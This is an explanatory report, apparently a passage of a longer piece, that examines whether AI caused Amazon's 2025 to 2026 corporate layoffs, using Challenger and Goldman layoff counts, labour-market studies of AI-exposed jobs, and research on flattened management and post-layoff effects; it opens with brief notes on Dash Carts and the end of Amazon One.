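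Redesigned Dash Carts, the shopping carts that add up a shopper's bill, are moving to Whole Foods. One regular at the Central District store told GeekWire that the cart's running total had kept him from accidentally spending $200.

Amazon discontinued Amazon One, its palm-payment service, citing limited customer adoption. A notice on a terminal in the Central District store gave 3 June 2026 as the date the service would end at retail businesses.

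## What outside research says about AI and management layers

Outside research suggests AI had not yet taken over most of the work Amazon cut, though executives may have been acting on what they expected it to do. Studies of other large companies show that many have removed management layers, but that doing so did not always move decisions down to more junior staff.

### Three claims about AI and layoffs

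When people say that AI caused a layoff, they may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What it means | What to expect at Amazon if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | AI already does the work of the people who left | Cuts concentrated in jobs that AI does well, and the same output with fewer staff |
| Anticipation | Executives cut jobs because they think AI will do the work later | Heavier workloads or dropped tasks at first, and rehiring if the tools disappoint |
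| AI washing | Executives cut jobs for other reasons but credit AI because it sounds forward-looking | Prominent talk of AI, but no tool that does the work of the people who left |

Employees can also find it hard to tell the claims apart. N. Lee Plumb, his team's head of "AI enablement", lost his job in the January round even though Amazon had identified him as a top user of its coding tool Kiro, according to an Associated Press report in Carrier Management (2026). Plumb suspected that a bloated company could cut staff, attribute the cuts to AI and have "a value story" for investors. He was also running for Congress on a platform critical of the technology industry.

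Karan Girotra, a management professor at Cornell University, told the AP that most of the gains from AI go to individual employees, who finish their work earlier. If ten people each save a tenth of their time, their employer can cut one job without losing output only if it reorganises the work so that nine people can do all of it. Girotra was not convinced that Amazon had done this, and thought it was still shrinking after its pandemic hiring.

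### How Challenger counted Amazon's cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most widely quoted count of layoffs attributed to AI. According to HR Dive, each month it totals the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by reason, using public statements and government filings. The figures below come from the firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) and *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026).

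| Reason | Cuts announced in October 2025 | Cuts announced in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 31,039 | 7,624 |
| Restructuring | 7,588 | 20,044 |
| Cost-cutting | 50,437 | 3,832 |
| Market and economic conditions | 21,104 | 28,392 |
| Closing of a store, unit or plant | 16,739 | 12,738 |

The reports do not list the employers under each reason, but the 14,000 job cuts that Amazon announced could not all have been counted under restructuring in October, because that category's total was smaller.

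The firm also seems to have counted 30,000 Amazon jobs that month, the number in the Reuters leak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted its chief executive, John Challenger, as saying "48,000 from UPS, potentially 30,000 from Amazon". The October report lists 40,108 cuts in Washington state, more than in the previous nine months combined. If Amazon accounted for only 14,000, other employers in the state would have had to announce about 26,000, which is hard to believe.

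Only the cost-cutting category was large enough to include UPS's job cuts, and it could not have included Amazon's as well. If the firm gave each company one reason and counted 30,000 Amazon jobs, they could only have been in the AI category, where they would have made up all but about 1,000 of that month's cuts. If it counted 14,000, they could have been under AI, economic conditions or closings.

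Challenger, Gray & Christmas cannot have counted Amazon's January layoffs in its AI category, because the 16,000 cuts were more than twice the category's total. The firm wrote that Amazon was restructuring its layers of management. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thought that overhiring and surplus layers explained the cuts better than AI did.

The firm therefore probably attributed Amazon's October cuts to AI and its January cuts to restructuring, although Galetti had presented them as one reorganisation. It may also have counted 16,000 jobs twice, because it left its October total at 153,074 in the January report.

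These choices also affect national estimates of layoffs attributed to AI. Fortune (2026) and others have used the firm's 2025 national total of about 55,000 AI-attributed cuts, or 4.5 percent of all announced cuts, to show that AI was a minor cause of layoffs. If 30,000 of those were Amazon's, the rest of the country accounted for about 25,000, or roughly 2 percent of all announced cuts.

Journalists also disagreed about AI's role in the October round. Bloomberg's *Job Cuts From Amazon to Target Flash Warning for US Labor Market* (2025) said that Amazon had blamed AI. But an Amazon spokesperson told CFO Dive that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of the cuts, and the company told the AP the same in January.

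### What the national counts measure

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and said were due to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

Challenger's total for nearly the same period was about 193,000, based on figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The two totals are close, but both are based on employers' explanations, so their agreement is not evidence that the explanations are true. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes the same point about Challenger's figures.

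The counts can be too high even when employers are honest. Announced cuts may include vacant positions, and some may never happen, according to CME Group (2025). In November 2026 Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, in *Challenger Report*). Such a plan enters the monthly figures years before many of the jobs disappear.

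The counts can also be too low because they leave out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after people leave. Challenger also put 20,219 cuts in 2025 in a separate category, "technological update (possibly AI)", which Andy Challenger suspected included some AI-related layoffs.

Goldman's modelling as of June 2026 suggested that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs that AI adds. The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month over three and a half years. The periods differ, but the gap is consistent with AI reducing employment partly through slower hiring.

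Challenger's monthly figures also change too sharply to be a reliable measure of how much work AI is doing. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI is unlikely to have stopped replacing people in the autumn and then started again. A few large announcements can determine a month's total, as Amazon's probably did in October 2025.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

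Surveys of executives suggest that many companies have cut jobs in anticipation of AI. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of about 1,000 executives. Sixty percent said their organisations had reduced headcount because of what they expected from AI, but only 2 percent reported large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

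The survey makes it more plausible that Jassy acted on his June 2025 forecast, but it did not ask about Amazon's decision in particular.

In a survey of 750 US finance chiefs, reported in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 44 percent planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, but the planned cuts totaled only about 0.4 percent of all jobs, according to News Quantified. The same percentage of Amazon's workforce would be about 6,300 people, roughly a fifth of the number it cut. Amazon might well have cut more than average because it is a technology company with many programmers.

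Goldman's survey of its own bankers found such a difference between industries. According to Fortune (2025), the bankers reported that 11 percent of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI, compared with 31 percent of those in technology, media and communications. The bankers were describing their clients' decisions, and the clients may have given them the same explanation they gave investors.

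### Whether Amazon was AI washing

Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thought companies were under "a lot of pressure" to tell investors and boards that they were adopting AI, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). An executive under that pressure might prefer mentioning AI to admitting they hired too many people.

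In a December 2025 survey described in the blog post *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, 59 percent of hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better" than financial trouble. Only 9 percent said AI had replaced anyone. A blog is a weak source, and hiring managers do not usually decide how a company explains a mass layoff.

Investors have not reliably rewarded companies for attributing layoffs to AI. Goldman's analysts found that shares fell an average of 2 percent after recent layoff announcements, even when companies attributed the cuts to automation and AI, according to Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs*. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that shares fell at 56 percent of 23 large companies after they announced AI-related layoffs. The average fall was 25 percent, large enough that other bad news probably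 contributed.

Executives may not have known this when they chose their words. Goldman's analysts also found that investors punished companies more harshly for citing restructuring, so AI could still have been the safer explanation.

Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026) uses Amazon as an example, citing Jassy's June forecast. But Amazon did not consistently attribute its layoffs to AI. Jassy told investors that AI was not really behind the October cuts, and Galetti did not mention it in her January memo. The AI-washing charge fits Galetti's October memo better, because she named AI as a reason to be leaner without linking it to any particular job.

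Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that the company had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were handling many of the conversations. Outsiders can check a claim this specific by asking how many conversations the agents handle and how often they need help from a person. Amazon has made no comparable statement about any of the jobs it cut.

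### Studies of jobs exposed to AI

Economists compare occupations so that they don't have to rely on employers' explanations. They call an occupation "exposed" if AI could perform or speed up many of its tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning and construction are not.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of young people in jobs more exposed to AI had fallen relative to less exposed jobs. They used the records of millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs at the same company, so a bad year at one employer could not by itself produce the result.

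"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. A relative fall can be much larger than the number of jobs lost. Suppose an employer has 100 young workers in each group. If the less exposed group grows to 110 and the more exposed group shrinks to 96, the relative fall is about 13 percent, although only four jobs have gone.

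The main objection is that interest rates were rising in late 2022 and technology companies were ending their hiring boom, so young programmers might have struggled even without AI chatbots. Excluding technology companies and computing jobs produced similar results. That is a good answer for the economy as a whole but less helpful for Amazon, because the objection may still hold for the excluded companies.

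The gap seems to have grown. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put employment among young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI about 19 percent below its expected level, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. On average, pay and hours changed by nearly the same amount for chatbot users and non-users, and the data were good enough to rule out an effect larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

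The Danish data end in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that can write and test software with little help. So the study is good evidence that early chatbots did not quickly put people out of work, but weak evidence about the effects of the tools Amazon had in late 2025.

If Amazon had 350,000 corporate employees and cut 30,000, the other 320,000 would have to get about 9 percent more done to make up for them. That is three times the 3 percent Danish saving, and Amazon would have to turn all of the saved time into useful work. Engineers with good coding agents could plausibly have gained that much by the end of 2025, but it is less plausible that every department that lost staff did.

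Two other groups of researchers used the same US government household survey and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in August 2025 that unemployment had risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI. The correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They thought this might be an early stage of "AI-driven job displacement". But many of these occupations had grown quickly during the pandemic, so the correlation could partly reflect the end of that boom.

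The Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole economy and reported in October 2025 that it had found no clear sign of disruption. The mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than it had when computers and the internet were spreading, and some of that change had started before ChatGPT appeared.

Both findings can be right, because a serious loss in a few occupations hardly changes the national mix of occupations. If an occupation with 1 percent of all jobs lost a tenth of its workers, the mix would move by about 0.1 percentage points. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists reached a similar view in August 2026, describing AI's effects on jobs as visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

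### Testing the AI claims at Amazon

If AI affected Amazon as it affected the companies in the Stanford study, the youngest employees should have lost the most. The leaked figures suggest otherwise, since more than 78 percent of the roles cut in October were in grades L5 to L7, which are above entry level.

This counts against replacement, but not decisively, because a company that needs fewer junior programmers can stop hiring them, and that would not show up in layoff notices. Figures on Amazon's hiring of new graduates would be better evidence than its layoff notices, but the company does not publish them.

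A second test is whether jobs exposed to AI, such as software engineering, lost a larger share of their staff than other office jobs. Amazon has not published the staff numbers needed to calculate this.

The most direct test of whether AI replaced workers would be whether teams produced as much after losing people. Amazon's rising sales don't show this, because they depend on warehouses, prices and demand for cloud computing. Useful measures would be how many software changes a team releases, how often those changes fail and how long merchants wait for help. Steady output would not be evidence of replacement if it was only due to people working longer hours.

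Rehiring could help show whether Amazon cut jobs because AI was already doing the work or because it expected AI to do it later. If Amazon cut jobs too early, it would eventually have to advertise similar ones again, which it would have less reason to do if AI had already taken over the work.

### What happens when companies remove layers

In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf examined job descriptions and reporting lines at more than 300 large US companies from 1986 to the late 1990s and found that the companies had become flatter. The average number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter.

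Maria Guadalupe and Wulf later studied what causes flattening, using the 1989 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, which exposed some industries to much more new competition than others. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* (2010), they found that companies facing a larger increase in competition removed more management levels. Companies did not choose their industry's tariff cuts to suit their management structures, so this is fairly strong evidence that competition causes flattening.

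That finding makes Galetti's October argument for a leaner Amazon more credible. If AI has increased competition, a company might remove layers in response even if no software can do the managers' jobs.

In *The Flattened Firm* (2012), Wulf combined the records of company structure with interviews and data on how executives spent their time, and concluded that flatter firms can have more control and decision-making at the top. With fewer people in between, a chief executive deals directly with division heads and can intervene more easily in their work. Flattening therefore does not necessarily give junior employees more freedom.

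This matters for Amazon because Jassy wanted employees to make more decisions themselves. If Amazon removes a director who used to relay product plans to a vice president, the product team might start making the decisions. But the vice president might instead start reviewing every plan, leaving the team with no more authority than before. Jassy has said only that decisions are faster. Amazon could find out whether teams gained authority by recording who approves decisions before and after a reorganisation.

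Wulf's results apply imperfectly to Amazon. She and her colleagues studied the levels between the chief executive and division heads, whereas most of Amazon's October cuts seem to have been several levels lower. The companies they studied also operated before most office work moved onto shared software, which lets senior managers follow a project without reports from middle managers.

Jassy has also said that he wants Amazon to work like a startup. In *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), Saerom Lee studied a large sample of new video game companies and found that flat ones tended to do better creatively but worse commercially. Lee argued that flat companies had too few managers to direct their employees, who could drift into power struggles or aimless exploration. Amazon may have thousands of spare managers, while a startup with 30 employees may have none, so removing managers could help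 Amazon even if it would harm the startup.

Which managers a company cuts may matter as much as how many. Ethan Mollick's *People and Process, Suits and Innovators* (2012) compared video games made by different combinations of people. Differences between middle managers explained about 22 percent of the variation in the games' revenue, against about 7 percent for designers. If that is even roughly true of software teams at Amazon, removing a good manager to eliminate a layer could be an expensive mistake, while removing a poor one could improve the team's results as well as eliminate the layer.

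### What layoffs do to the people who stay

Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found that layoffs lead more people to resign. In *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008), they estimated that cutting 1 percent of a workforce was associated with a 31 percent rise in the resignation rate. At a company where 10 percent of staff normally resign each year, the rate would rise to about 13 percent. For 350,000 office employees, that is almost 11,000 extra resignations a year.

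The effect may have been smaller at Amazon, because other technology companies were also cutting jobs and its employees had fewer jobs to move to. Two of Reuters' sources said too few people had resigned over the office attendance rule. Any extra resignations would have saved Amazon more money, but it could not have chosen who left.

Teresa Amabile and Regina Conti studied a company more like Amazon in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (1999). They surveyed employees of the company, a large technology firm, before, during and after a major layoff. Creativity fell during the cuts and recovered modestly afterwards. Much of the decline came from employees expecting further cuts and from the break-up of stable teams.

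Amazon created both conditions. After the October round, the Reuters leak gave employees reason to expect another, and they waited three months for it. The smaller cuts of 2026 then gave them more reason to worry. If Amabile and Conti's results apply, Amazon would have harmed its employees' creativity less by making all the cuts at once.

Research on later financial performance is less clear. Deepak Datta and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies in *Causes and Effects of Employee Downsizing* (2010) and found mixed results for profitability. Companies often cut jobs because they are already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of the layoffs from those of the trouble. Amazon cut jobs while its profits were high, which makes struggling companies a poor guide to its results. The consultancy Gartner studied companies that, like Amazon, were investing in AI, and found that layoffs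 did not improve the return on that investment, according to TechNews.
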